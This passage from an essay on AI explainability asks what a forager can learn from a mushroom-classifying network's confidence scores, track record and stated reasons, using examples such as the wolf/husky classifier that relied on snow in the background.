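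"Similar to this one" is harder to define. A score of 9 out of 10 is a claim about a group of cases, and the network's own encoding may determine which mushrooms belong to the group. The forager doesn't need to know how the group was formed if all her mushrooms come from the same woods as the ones used for testing. In a different country, she would need to know whether the new mushrooms were similar in the relevant way, and she can't learn that from the score.

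A bet adds a reason to be honest. Suppose the company that sells the network offers to pay the forager £9 if a verdict is wrong, in return for £1 if it is right. The company breaks even if 90% of its verdicts are correct, so the offer suggests it believes at least that many are. The forager doesn't need to understand how the network works, or even to trust what the company says about it. But to settle the bet, she and the company have to agree on what counts as poisonous. The offer is only evidence of what the company believes, and the company may be mistaken. And £9 would be little compensation if the forager ate a poisonous mushroom.

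An explainee who can recognise success and failure needs hardly any help from the explainer once the network has a track record. If the network has classified 300 mushrooms without a mistake, she can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a network with a 1% error rate would classify all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time. This is Achille and Soatto's continuous validation, stopped when she has enough evidence for her purposes. The estimate assumes that the next mushroom comes from the same mixture as the last 300.

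A track record is less helpful for deciding about a particular mushroom. A network that has been right 95 times out of 100 might make all its mistakes on one species. She could avoid them if she noticed the pattern, but that requires sorting the cases into kinds, which takes concepts, though not necessarily shared ones. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that noticing such patterns is difficult. The participants without scores had feedback on every case, including 20 practice cases, and still didn't rely on the program more when it was more likely to be right.

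Even a perfectly reliable measure of certainty doesn't explain why something is true. Johansson's doctors may be certain that he has lung cancer, but his family can still ask what caused it.

Probabilities without reasons are also hard to combine with other evidence. Suppose one mushroom network gives a 90% chance that a cap is poisonous and another gives 40%. If the cap was equally likely to be poisonous or safe to begin with, and the networks relied on unrelated evidence, we could multiply their odds of 9 to 1 and 2 to 3 to get 6 to 1, or about 86%. If both networks mainly responded to the same feature, this calculation would count it twice. The two probabilities don't show which case applies, but even a rough statement of the networks' reasons might.

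The forager has the same problem when she has information that the network lacks. For example, her camera's flash may make every cap look rougher than it is. She can't tell whether the flash matters from "poisonous, 9 times out of 10" alone. But if she learns that the classification depended on the cap's surface, she can take another photograph without the flash, even if she has no precise word for the texture.

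A reason can also reveal a fault that a good score hides. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier work in which explanations revealed that an image classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies was treating snow in the background as a sign of a wolf. If most of the wolves but few of the huskies in the test pictures were standing in snow, the classifier's confidence scores could have been accurate for those pictures and badly wrong for huskies photographed in snow. The word "snow", which people already knew, was enough to warn them about this.
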